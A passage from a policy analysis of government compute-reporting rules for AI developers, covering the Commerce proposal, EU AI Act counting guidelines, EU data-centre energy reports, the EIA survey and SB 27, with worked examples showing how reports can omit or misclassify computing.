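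The Chamber wanted annual reports, while CCIA and SIIA would have accepted two a year. Fewer filings would save work, but the figures would go out of date. If the largest runs grow 5x a year, they grow 1.5x between quarterly filings, 2.2x between half-yearly filings and 5x between annual ones. After a year, an annual report would be further from the current frontier than a typical outside estimate is from the true figure. CCIA also suggested letting companies confirm when nothing has changed, which would save work without losing information.

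SIIA also warned that BIS might receive more data than it could use. The growing number of models above a fixed threshold could make this worse. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would have passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 would have passed 10^25. Anthropic's recent statement suggests that 81 may be too high. Each company would file one report for all its runs, so the number of filings would grow more slowly than the number of models.

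Omaar (2024) argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* that the rule could disadvantage open-source AI, and asked BIS to adjust it for open models. Developers of open models could reasonably file a shorter form, because they usually publish enough to calculate pre-training compute. They would still need to report plans and abandoned runs, which they rarely publish.

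The most fundamental objection is that compute may be the wrong thing to measure. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, though it has only 4.5% as many parameters. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that a model trained below a threshold might match those above it if its users use enough compute for inference.

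Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker that regulators should use compute only as a first filter to decide which models deserve closer examination. Collecting compute figures is also different from using them to judge a model's risk. If the relationship between compute and ability is changing, researchers need figures on both for many models to see how, and Costa found both for only seven. Reports could also include a company's total inference compute, though that wouldn't show how much any one user used on a hard problem.

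Hooker criticizes the laws for defining FLOP too loosely, which is a reason to improve the reports. She calls for standardized reporting herself. CCIA and SIIA asked BIS for a consistent way to measure compute, drawing on principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Hooker's objection to fixed thresholds is harder to answer, because a threshold also determines who has to file. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would probably miss many leading models. She would prefer one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, but officials couldn't calculate a compute percentile without figures from developers below it too. A test based on a company's total spending on computing would avoid this problem, because the largest developers would have to file whatever the size of their individual runs.

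## What a report can leave out

A company can answer every question on a reporting form correctly and still leave out most of its computing, because the form covers only the runs, machines and companies that meet its definitions. A company may also leave things out deliberately, but most gaps would arise even if every company were honest and careful. Omissions bias an estimated growth rate only if the missing share changes over time.

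### Experiments and other small runs

Suppose a small American developer called Alder has to report each training run above 10^26 FLOP, as it would have under the Commerce proposal. The table shows Alder's research computing for one year.

| Use of computing | FLOP | Included in the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Final training of its one released model | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 800 experiments, averaging 2 × 10^23 each | 1.6 × 10^26 | No, each is far below the threshold |
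| A smaller model that Alder never released | 0.6 × 10^26 | No, it is below the threshold |
| Synthetic data from existing models | 0.6 × 10^26 | No, this is inference |
| Total | 4.0 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 (30%) |

Alder accurately reports the size of one run and that no other run passed the threshold. The report still covers less than a third of Alder's research computing, and the experiments together used more computing than the final run.

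Final runs may well take a smaller share of spending at real developers than at Alder. Denain and Wu found shares of 9.6% to 22.6% at three companies of very different sizes. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, while Z.ai and MiniMax spent $216 million and $141 million in the 12-month periods studied. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders, which would make final runs a larger share of their spending. MiniMax's high share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on the uncertain estimate for its Hailuo video models, and it falls to 12.2% without them.

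The evidence is too limited for forecasters to reliably estimate a company's research compute from its final training runs. They would have to multiply the compute used in those runs by about four for MiniMax and about ten for OpenAI.

The compute used in a model's final training run can fall while the total used to develop it rises. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more in total. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A report limited to final runs could therefore have shown a decline while the company's research was expanding rapidly.

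A fixed threshold can also exaggerate growth. If Alder did two-thirds as much of everything the year before, its final run took 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP and it had nothing to report. Its reported compute would then jump from zero to 1.2 × 10^26, although its research computing grew only 1.5-fold. Raising the threshold can have the opposite effect. The law firm Steptoe notes that BIS expected to update its technical limits over time. Each increase would have removed some runs from the reports, which could look like a slowdown unless BIS kept collecting figures under the old limit for a while.

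Lowering the threshold has limited benefit. At 10^25 FLOP, Alder would also have to report its unreleased model, but the report would still cover only 45% of its research computing. The threshold would have to be 500 times lower than the original to include a typical experiment, which would add hundreds of entries to the report. It would be easier to ask for a company-wide total for research computing and a list of the largest runs, though the company would then have the problem of deciding what counts as research.

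### Companies and sites outside the law

The Commerce proposal covered American companies and their foreign branches, but Steptoe points out that it didn't mention subsidiaries. Unlike a branch, a subsidiary is a separate legal company, so a foreign subsidiary's cluster would apparently have been exempt even if its American parent used it every day.

Reports that leave out foreign subsidiaries' chips would understate how fast an American developer's computing is growing if a larger share of its new capacity than of its existing capacity were abroad. Suppose a company expands from 100,000 chips to 300,000 in a year, and a foreign subsidiary buys half of the new ones. The company's reports would show its fleet doubling when it had tripled.

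In their accounts, listed companies already combine the figures of every company they control. A compute report could do the same and list capacity by country.

Foreign developers are harder to include. Reports required by American law would omit DeepSeek's training runs in China. For now this would have little effect on a world total, since Chinese customers had officially bought only about 6% of the computing capacity sold by the end of 2025. But anyone comparing the two countries would have to use reported figures for the United States and outside estimates for China. The EU's AI Act partly avoids this problem because it applies to any developer, wherever based, that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. It doesn't help with models that a foreign developer keeps for internal use.

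### Rented chips

Many of the largest users of AI chips rent them, and a company can quickly start renting out computing capacity, as SpaceX has done with Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI.

It is unclear whether renting a large cluster would have counted as "coming into possession of" it under the Commerce proposal. A tenant might reasonably think the owner should report the cluster, while the owner might think the tenant should because the tenant trains the models, in which case neither would report it. If both report it, a careless analyst will count the same chips twice.

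Leaving out rented chips or counting them twice distorts the growth trend when renting becomes more common. Suppose the industry's capacity grows 3x, from 100 units to 300, while the rented share rises from 20% to 60%. If nobody reports rented chips, the reported total grows only 1.5x, from 80 to 120. If owners and tenants both report them and nobody removes the duplicates, it grows 4x, from 120 to 480.

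More than half of the data centres that filed energy reports in the EU's first round were colocation centres, which provide space, power and cooling for customers' own servers. According to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), their operators may not have access to data about the servers, or may have promised customers that they would keep it confidential. The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA) reports that one of its board members asked at a meeting whether operators would be liable if customers didn't pass on the data.

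The same problem could easily arise in AI. A cloud company knows how many chips a developer rents and for how long, but it may not know which hours went into which training run. The developer knows how the hours were used, but may not know about the building's power supply or how many other customers share it.

Even audited disclosures can omit part of a company's computing. Denain and Wu found that Z.ai's stock market prospectus gave what the company paid for outside computing used in research, but no separate figure for research use of its own hardware.

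The best solution is to make both chip owners and their tenants report. Owners would list their chips and tenants, and tenants would list the chips they rented and what they used them for. Some chips would be reported twice, but removing a duplicate is much easier than finding a cluster that neither side reported. If each site had an official identification number, a regulator could match the entries and remove the duplicates.

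### Clusters that don't fit the definition

The Commerce proposal counted machines as one cluster if fast enough links "transitively connected" them, so if machine A has such a link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster.

Suppose a campus has three halls, each with 60,000 H100s, and the links between the halls carry 200 gigabits per second, less than the proposal's minimum of 300. Each hall has a 16-bit peak of 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, below the threshold of 10^20, so the owner wouldn't have to report any of them, even though their combined peak is 1.8 × 10^20. The slower links would make it harder to train one model across all three halls, but a developer could still use the halls for three separate runs or thousands of experiments.

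A definition based on buildings gives a different answer. A proposed American energy survey would include campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to a Taiwanese news article, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The survey would include the three halls regardless of how fast their links are. But it could miss a large cluster spread across distant campuses with fast connections, because it would record each campus separately.

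The definition of a cluster mainly affects the trend in the size of the largest one. If developers start training across several sites, reports about single sites may show the largest cluster levelling off while the largest usable group of chips keeps growing. A definition based on link speed could produce a sudden jump in reported size if an owner only upgraded the cables between two existing halls.

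Regulators could avoid most of this by asking for a list of the chips at every site above a modest size and the speed of the links between halls and sites. Analysts could then use whichever definition of a cluster suited their question, and recalculate earlier years if the definition changed.

### Events between filing dates

The quarterly schedule in the Commerce proposal would sometimes have delayed the report of a run, but not omitted it. If a developer with a site as large as Colossus 2 decided on 20 April to do a two-day run above the threshold and finished it that month, BIS might not have learned of it until the filing due on 15 July. Such delays hardly affect the growth rate over several years, but they can make the most recent quarter look too low.

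Some forms could leave out computing that no later report would include. If a form required only the capacity on the last day of a quarter, it would omit a cluster rented for eight weeks in the middle. Reporting total chip-hours for the quarter would include that cluster. A long run could also go unreported if the form applied the threshold separately to each quarter. For example, Alder's final run might have taken 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP in one quarter and 0.5 × 10^26 in the next, each below the threshold. The Commerce proposal avoided this by applying its threshold to the whole run.

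Interim reports can reduce the delay if companies know what event should trigger one. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the EU when they commit resources to a large run, before training begins. This is a good trigger because a commitment usually leaves a dated contract or internal approval. They also call for clearer guidance on how sure a developer has to be that a model will pass the threshold. Without that guidance, two developers with identical plans might notify the EU months apart.

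IAPS also wanted reports between filing dates, and asked BIS to let individual employees and third parties report voluntarily. An employee may know about an unexpectedly successful run long before the company prepares its next filing.

### What happened when the EU required reports

The EU's data centre reports are the best-documented example of how incomplete mandatory reports can be. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy use, water use and other figures every year. The first reports to the European database, covering 2023, were due by 15 September 2024.

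By June 2025, 770 of the EU's estimated 2,199 data centres (35%) had reported, according to the European Commission. The proportion was 73% in Germany and 50% in France, but 15% in Ireland and 7% in Sweden. Six countries supplied no usable figures.

The 35% is the share of an estimated 2,199 data centres of all sizes that filed, so the share among those above 500 kilowatts could be higher. Nobody knew how many centres had to file, so the compliance rate is unknown. The estimate also relies heavily on a directory that operators join voluntarily, and there may be many more data centres than the directory lists. Only 608 of the 770 filers were known to exceed 500 kilowatts. Some of the others were in Germany, where the national threshold is 300 kilowatts, and some hadn't stated their installed power.

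Governments caused much of the shortfall. Dietrich (2025), in *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*, found that at the end of January 2025 three countries still hadn't appointed anyone to start the process, so operators there couldn't file. Twenty-one countries hadn't passed the necessary national rules. Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, and some operators had trouble uploading reports for many sites at once.

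Many of the reports that did arrive contained mistakes. Only 76.8% of the filers were rated reliable in the European Commission's study after a check for implausible values. Some entries implied that a data centre had run at full power for more than the 8,760 hours in a year.

A few large errors can make an average useless. Filers reported averages of 17,075 kilowatts of installed IT power and 15.5 million kilowatt-hours of annual IT energy use, equal to only about 900 hours a year at full power. The medians, 1,287 kilowatts and 5.4 million kilowatt-hours, imply about 4,200 hours, which is much more plausible. Most likely, some operators entered their power in the wrong unit.

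Reporting improved only modestly in the next round in the Netherlands, the first country to publish its figures. Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) counted 104 Dutch data centres that had reported, 24 more than the year before. Estimates of the number in the country ranged from 184 to 289, so between 36% and 57% had reported. Of the 104, 27% gave no figures for energy use. These centres had 48% of the reported floor space and were on average about 2.5 times as large as those that gave figures. Counting complete reports would therefore make the data look more complete than they were.

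Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) concludes that worries about confidentiality also compromised the second round of reporting across the EU.

The European Commission first tried to make filing easier. By September 2025 it had published a user manual, a guide for operators and answers to common questions, and in March 2026 it added a list of national contacts, according to its page on the scheme. The Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) would set a stricter timetable, revise the confidentiality clause and clarify national governments' duties. It would also drop questions about data traffic, which some operators had found difficult to answer.

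Under the new rules, each data centre that reports will automatically receive a public label rating its energy and water use. The Commission published the regulation in September 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to scrutinize it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The law firm Linklaters gives 15 August 2027 as the deadline for the first labels. The labels might lead more data centres to report, because customers will be able to see which ones don't have a label.

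### How far the comparison applies to AI developers

A regulator collecting reports from a handful of AI developers would probably avoid the EU's worst problems. It wouldn't have to wait for 27 governments, and it could call any company that missed a deadline or reported an impossible number. The major developers answered BIS's survey in 2024, which is more direct evidence of how they would respond than the European data centre reports. But that was a single survey, and companies might answer later ones more slowly.

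Problems with tenants' data and confidentiality would apply at least as much to AI. Uncertainty about who has to file would also apply, though on a smaller scale. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above its thresholds.

With so few companies, one missing report also matters much more. Going by Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025, if OpenAI missed one quarter and filed for the next, the five leading developers' combined capacity would appear to grow by about 40% even if no company had added a chip. The EU figures have a similar problem, because any growth between the first two rounds could come partly from operators filing for the first time. Analysts can reduce the problem by comparing only those that filed in both periods.

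### The American energy survey

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is trying to collect similar data, but it has no results that could show how complete such a survey would be. In March 2026 it began three voluntary pilot studies, in Texas, in Washington state, and in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one data centre (EIA, 2026). The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the pilots were voluntary and covered only a fraction of the country's data centres. It also reported that the EIA planned to finish the pilots by 30 September and follow them with a mandatory survey.

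On 27 November the EIA proposed an annual national survey of data centres with at least 1 megawatt of IT capacity. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend about 8.7 hours each on the form. The notice doesn't specify whether they would have to answer, and Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots.

The 1-megawatt threshold is low enough to include every site that matters for frontier training. A megawatt can power roughly 800 H100s, while a cluster would need about 101,000 to pass the Commerce proposal's threshold. But the survey is about energy, so it wouldn't show which developer used the chips or for what. The EIA would also publish only combined figures.

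A legal challenge can leave a regulator with no data. In 2024 the EIA used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, but the survey stopped after two companies sued, as Kearney reported for Reuters. The companies argued that the survey was rushed and invasive. A few wealthy AI developers could bring a similar case, especially if a regulator skipped the usual public comment period. The EIA is taking comments on its new proposal until 26 January 2027.

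### Knowing who should have filed

Without a list of who should file, officials in Europe and the United States can't easily tell which reports are missing. The Commerce proposal's nil returns (confirmations that a company had nothing new to report) would have solved only part of this problem, because they applied only to companies that had already filed. If a company had never filed, officials couldn't have told whether it was below the thresholds or had overlooked the rule.

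Officials would have such a list if they required a nil return from every company that spent more than a set amount on AI computing each year. The FRONTIER Act's register of large developers could serve the same purpose. Small companies would do little extra work, since most would fall below the spending threshold and the rest could confirm in a few lines that they had no large runs or clusters.

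When a report is late, officials should mark it as missing instead of recording a zero, and use the company's previous figure as a temporary estimate. If they publish a total, they should also publish how many companies were expected to file and how many did. For the EU's first round, only the number that filed was known.

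## How the same computing can be put in the wrong category

Even a company that reports all its computing has to sort it into categories, such as training, serving customers and safety research. Many of the boundaries are unclear, so honest companies could sort identical work differently. Their choices can put a model on either side of a legal threshold, and if a company changes how it sorts computing between two filings, the change can look like growth.

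### Training or inference

Training was easy to tell from inference when developers trained mostly on human-written text. Models now generate much of the training data, and a model answering a practice question does the same kind of arithmetic as one answering a customer.

Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference most closely. For a model with N parameters, generating one token of a practice attempt takes about 2N FLOP, and training on that token takes another 6N. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation is a quarter of the total. If it trains on only one attempt in four, it uses 8N for generation for every 6N for training, so generation is 57% of the total. In that case, a developer that classified all generation as inference would report less than half of the compute its reinforcement learning used.

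Some of this work differs from testing only in its purpose. In a safety evaluation, a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results, much as in reinforcement learning. The work is training if the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights, and evaluation if only the staff see them.

The purpose of computing can also change after the company has filed its report. For example, the computing used to generate a conversation with a customer in March is inference. If the developer selects that conversation as training data in June, the computing arguably belongs to training, but the company has already reported it as inference for the first quarter.

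### Two published counting rules

The 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its number format. Developers would leave out discarded versions of a model, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. They would also leave out recomputation, which repeats calculations to save memory. Models that work together but weren't trained jointly would each have a separate total. Approximations would be acceptable if together they change the result by less than 5%.

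The brief doesn't mention synthetic data or practice attempts, so developers who follow it could reasonably disagree about both. It also accepts a rough hardware method that multiplies chip-days by peak speed and ignores utilization. For DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, that would give 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the figure from counting operations. The Forum sees the method mainly as a way to narrow down which models need a more careful calculation.

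The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that, as a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the AI Act on them.

| Kind of computing | Does it count under the Commission's guidelines? |
|---|---|
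| Anything that directly contributes to changing the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | No |
| Experiments that help only through what people learn from them | No |
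| Training a teacher model used for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model (a separate model that scores attempts) | No |
| Recomputation to save memory | No |

The Commission requires a developer that starts from another model's weights to add all the compute that went into them. If the developer instead trains on the model's private outputs for a similar purpose, it has to add only the compute used to generate those outputs, which may be far less.

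The Commission also treats discarded work a little inconsistently. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts all 100, because the developer needed them to find the best 10. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that trains three versions of a model and releases the best, but the two rejected versions would probably be excluded as experiments whose only product is human knowledge.

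Under the guidelines, a single model can have two correct compute totals. The cumulative count described above determines whether a model poses a systemic risk. For models without systemic risk, "training compute" means only the compute that directly contributes to changing the weights, which excludes generating synthetic data. Figures for a small model and a large one may therefore measure different quantities.

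### One project, four totals

Suppose a developer called Birch is about to release a language model in Europe. Birch did most of the training in one main run. An older and larger model, the teacher, generated private synthetic data for that run, and Birch then used reinforcement learning to train the model further. Birch also trained a branch of the model on a different mix of data, but abandoned that branch when it scored worse.

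The table applies four rules to the project. The first is Heim and Koessler's 2024 advice to count only pre-training. The last, invented for comparison, counts everything the project drew on.

| Part of the project | FLOP | Pre-training only | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 7 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 10^24 | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
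| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^24 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abandoned branch | 3 × 10^24 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 1.5 × 10^25 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Total | | 7 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^25 |

The highest total is about four times the lowest, even though Birch's records are perfect and the arithmetic is correct. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between them. Under the Forum's rule, the model could fall on either side of that threshold, depending on a detail missing from the brief. The range would be wider if Birch didn't count the computing used to generate practice attempts as part of reinforcement learning.

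Under the Commission's rule, the total also depends on details of the project. If Birch had used a synthetic dataset that someone else had already published, the total would be 9 × 10^24, below the threshold. If it had averaged the abandoned branch's weights into the final model, the total would be 1.4 × 10^25. If it had started from the teacher's weights as well as using the teacher's outputs, the total would be 2.6 × 10^25.

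The Commission allows an error of 30% either side of the reported figure. Birch's 1.1 × 10^25 could therefore correspond to a true value anywhere from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25. This allowance is reasonable for an estimate that developers should make before training starts, and it is much narrower than the factor of three in Epoch's best confidence label. But for any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true value could be on either side of the threshold.

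If Birch notifies the Commission, it should give its total to two significant figures and describe how it calculated the total, including any approximations. That description may be the most useful part for anyone comparing developers, because they can't tell from the total alone which parts of the project Birch counted.

Counting everything captures the teacher's training, which gives a distilled model some of its ability. Epoch AI observes that current regulations often leave out distillation and synthetic data. But Birch may not know how much compute went into a teacher that belongs to another company. The rule also inflates industry totals. If five developers each train a model on outputs from the same teacher, adding up their reports would count the teacher's 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP five times.

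### New model or modification

Developers often continue to train a model after releasing it. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, and it treats any further development by the same developer as part of the same model. Suppose a model has used 8 × 10^24 FLOP at release, and two later rounds of reinforcement learning add 1.5 × 10^24 each. The second round brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, so the model passes the EU threshold after release. The Commission expects developers to keep tracking compute for this reason.

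An analyst could easily mistake the two updates for new models. The three releases would have cumulative totals of 8, 9.5 and 11 × 10^24 FLOP, and adding these gives 2.85 × 10^25. That sum is too high because it counts the original training three times. The developer used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

The Frontier Model Forum proposes a different solution for families of related models. If several variants of one pre-trained model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best of them in each period, for example every six months. This would save a lot of work for a regulator interested in risk, but it would leave forecasters without a record of the compute used to train the other variants.

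The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifying company doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original poses a systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't.

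Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and another company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to adapt it for medicine. If the company knows the original figure, its limit is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it hasn't created a new model. If it can't find or estimate the figure, its limit is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the same work counts as creating a new model. The classification therefore depends on what the original developer discloses.

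A modification that uses less than a third of the original model's training compute may not appear in anyone's report, because the original developer didn't do the work and the company that did doesn't count as the provider of a new model. This probably matters little for now, since the Commission says few modifications currently exceed that limit. When one does, the new provider has to document only its own changes, so adding the two companies' figures wouldn't count the original training twice.

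### Research, safety and customers on shared chips

Company-wide totals have a different problem, because a chip can answer customers during the day and run experiments at night. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose categories for dividing up all of a developer's computing and give an example of the result:

| Use | Share of computing |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
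| Serving customers, with the answers later used for training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Sorting the example's computing into SB 27's three uses (reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers) requires several judgements. The 2% of answers later used for training could count as serving customers or as research and development. The "other research" could count as research and development or as reducing risks. The idle chips don't fit any of the three uses, so a company might include them in the total or leave them out.

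Depending on these choices, the share for research and development ranges from 64% to 75%. To get the higher figure, the company would add both disputed categories to the 64% and divide by the 93% of computing that was in use. If it reported the lower figure one month and the higher figure the next, its research and development would appear to have grown by about a sixth.

Safety research is especially hard to separate from capabilities research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They concede that a crisp definition is difficult and that many edge cases exist. A company that classified projects by their main purpose could reasonably report much more safety work from the same logs.

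The same computing can also change category between documents. Dean and Larsen count practice attempts for reinforcement learning as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. Under the Commission's general rule, these attempts would count towards a model's training compute because they contribute to its capabilities. Each classification suits its purpose, but subtracting a figure based on one from a figure based on the other would give a meaningless result.

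### Number formats and cluster thresholds

The Commission and the Forum both count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. This works well for totals, because two runs that perform the same number of operations get the same figure. But it doesn't settle which format to use for a chip's peak speed, and the Commerce proposal didn't specify one for its cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second.

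| Peak speed used for each H100 | H100s needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| 16-bit: 989 trillion operations per second | 101,000 |
| 8-bit: 1,979 trillion | 50,500 |
| 8-bit with sparsity: 3,958 trillion | 25,300 |

With sparsity, a chip skips some multiplications by zero. Nvidia's data sheets often list the higher speeds this allows, although large training runs rarely benefit from it. The H100's 16-bit speed with sparsity is 1,979 trillion operations per second, the same as its 8-bit speed without sparsity, so the two are easy to confuse.

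A cluster of 75,000 H100s would be reportable at 8-bit speed but not at 16-bit speed. An owner that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit figures between filings would appear to have doubled its capacity with the same chips. Formats with fewer bits make the problem worse. Nvidia's B200 can also work with 4-bit numbers at about twice its 8-bit speed, so roughly 10,000 of them would reach the reporting threshold at 4-bit speed, compared with 40,000 at 16-bit speed.

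The same confusion can affect a training total calculated from hardware. In its worked example for H100s, the European Commission uses the 16-bit peak and assumes 50% utilization. A developer that measured its utilization against the 8-bit peak but multiplied it by the 16-bit peak would report half the true total.

Common monitoring software uses "utilization" to mean the share of time a chip is busy, but a compute estimate needs the share of peak speed the chip achieves. The first might be 95% when the second is only 40%, so using the first by mistake would make the total more than twice as large.

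### The measurement dispute over SB 27

Under SB 27, a project's category could help determine whether a company was obeying the law. As Lifland and colleagues describe the bill, its cap on research would include training, experiments and running AI agents. During the wait before a new model could help with research, the developer could still train and evaluate it, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security. According to Data Governance Signal, the state could also require a minimum share of computing to be used for reducing risks.

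The bill measures computing by counting operations, and it lets each developer choose how to measure them. Lifland and colleagues think this is open to abuse, and also unfair because a developer with many types of chip has more choices than a developer with few.

Even a company with only one type of chip could get very different answers. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and uses half for research and half to serve customers. The research chips use 8-bit numbers and reach 40% of their 8-bit peak. The chips serving customers use 4-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, but they perform half as many operations per second as the research chips.

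| What the company counts | Research share |
|---|---|
| Peak operations, using one format for all chips | 50% |
| Peak operations, using the format of each job | 33% |
| Operations the chips actually performed | 67% |

A cap of 60% would allow the first two results and forbid the third.

Lifland and colleagues are more concerned about models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, which are exempt from the cap and the waiting period. They think training methods are improving so quickly that a new model below that threshold could already beat the older, larger models that developers would be allowed to use. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. The $1 billion spending requirement for companies to be covered by the bill also counts only research on models above 10^25 FLOP.

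Birch's model would be above the threshold under the Commission's rule and below it under a rule that ignored synthetic data. If the bill also let developers choose whether to count synthetic data, two companies with identical projects could have different duties. If the monthly reports used the same definitions, they might also omit research using smaller models, and forecasters could then mistake a shift towards smaller models for a decline in research.

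Neither Becker nor the bill's sponsors are known to have replied to the criticism of the bill's measurements. Others have questioned the cap itself. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon is worried about limits based on shares of computing but supports other parts of the bill. The bill is days old, and its authors could still add a standard method of measurement.

### Itemized reports, fixed units and cost

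The most useful remedy is probably to make developers report each part of a project on a separate line. A regulator could calculate every total in the table above from Birch's five lines, and a forecaster could choose the total that suited their question. The law would still have to specify which lines count towards a threshold, but a poor choice would do less damage because officials could recalculate past totals under a better rule.

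The European Commission's consultation draft suggested 10^22 FLOP as a sign that a model was general-purpose, but the final version uses 10^23, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Orrick. The Commission also expects its list of excluded computing to change as technology develops.

A report should list the teacher model on its own line, with its name and, if known, its training compute. Officials could then consider the teacher when judging what a model might be able to do, but leave it out when adding up the industry's computing. For the same reason, reports of runs that continue from earlier weights should include the earlier model's name.

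For shared chips, Dean and Larsen propose that companies log each job's chip type, hours and other details. For inference, the log would also record whether the output is used in training. If a company decided in June to train on a customer's conversation from March, it could use that entry to correct its March figures. Dean and Larsen also propose that public reports briefly describe randomly chosen projects that the company classified as not improving capabilities, so that readers could see how it makes that judgment.

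An itemized report would reveal more to competitors about a developer's methods than a single total would, so the full version might have to stay confidential. Someone at the company would also still have to decide which line each job belongs on. A few worked examples in the instructions, like the Commission's 100 samples, would probably make those decisions more consistent than a longer definition would.

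Fixing the units is easier. In the simplest form, companies would report chip-hours by type of chip, and the regulator would convert them using one published table. Dean and Larsen propose that each company disclose its own conversion ratios. Readers could then undo the conversion, but the headline figures still wouldn't be comparable. A single table would suit some chips better than others, especially if it ignored memory. But if the same table applied to everyone every year, a change in the figures would at least reflect a change in chips or their use.

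Cost is a possible second measure, because it doesn't depend on a number format and companies already keep accounts. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to a California Assembly analysis. At $2 per H100-hour, 16-bit speed and 40% utilization, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, the same run would cost $94 million a year later and fall outside the bill. Because the bill required both conditions, its compute threshold would have mattered less each year.

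Cost also depends on how efficiently a company uses its chips. If Birch's main run reached 40% utilization and its reinforcement learning only 20%, reinforcement learning would account for 22% of their combined compute but 36% of their combined cost. Both figures would be correct, because compute measures how much arithmetic the chips did, while cost depends on how long they ran.

The same run could have quite different costs at two companies, because a developer that owns its chips has to choose how quickly to write off their price, while one that rents them has a bill. Using cost doesn't remove the problem of categories either, since an accountant still has to decide whether the abandoned branch and the teacher model belong to Birch's project. Cost would work better as an extra line on the form than as a second condition for filing. If a company reported much less compute than its spending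 would normally buy, officials could ask about the difference.

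## Checking reports against other records

A regulator checking compute reports has to find out whether the reported runs used as much compute as the developers stated, and whether anyone did a large run without reporting it. Erben and colleagues, in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treat these as separate tasks because they need different evidence. The regulator tests a declared run by looking for a record that contradicts the stated figure, but to rule out an undeclared run it has to know about every large cluster and what each was doing.

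*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division for treaties between states. It splits the second task into accounting for all the chips in known data centres and making sure there are no unknown data centres.

### Consistency and capacity

The least intrusive check is to compare two calculations of the same run's compute. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers calculate it once from the chips and once from the model's parameters and training data. The two results typically agree to within a factor of two, even when some inputs are guesses. The researchers suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer hasn't complied.

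A tenfold limit would catch a developer that counted all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters instead of only the active ones, an 18-fold overestimate, but not one that used the wrong number format, which only doubles the hardware figure. A regulator could reasonably ask for an explanation of any gap above twofold and keep the stronger presumption for gaps above tenfold. Even exact agreement between the two figures is limited evidence, because both come from the same company's records.

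The Commission can already do this check with documents that developers must provide on request, and Erben and colleagues consider the method highly feasible.

A second calculation compares a run with the hardware available for it. Suppose a developer reports 100,000 H100s and a run of 90 days. At 35% of the chips' 8-bit peak, they could have performed

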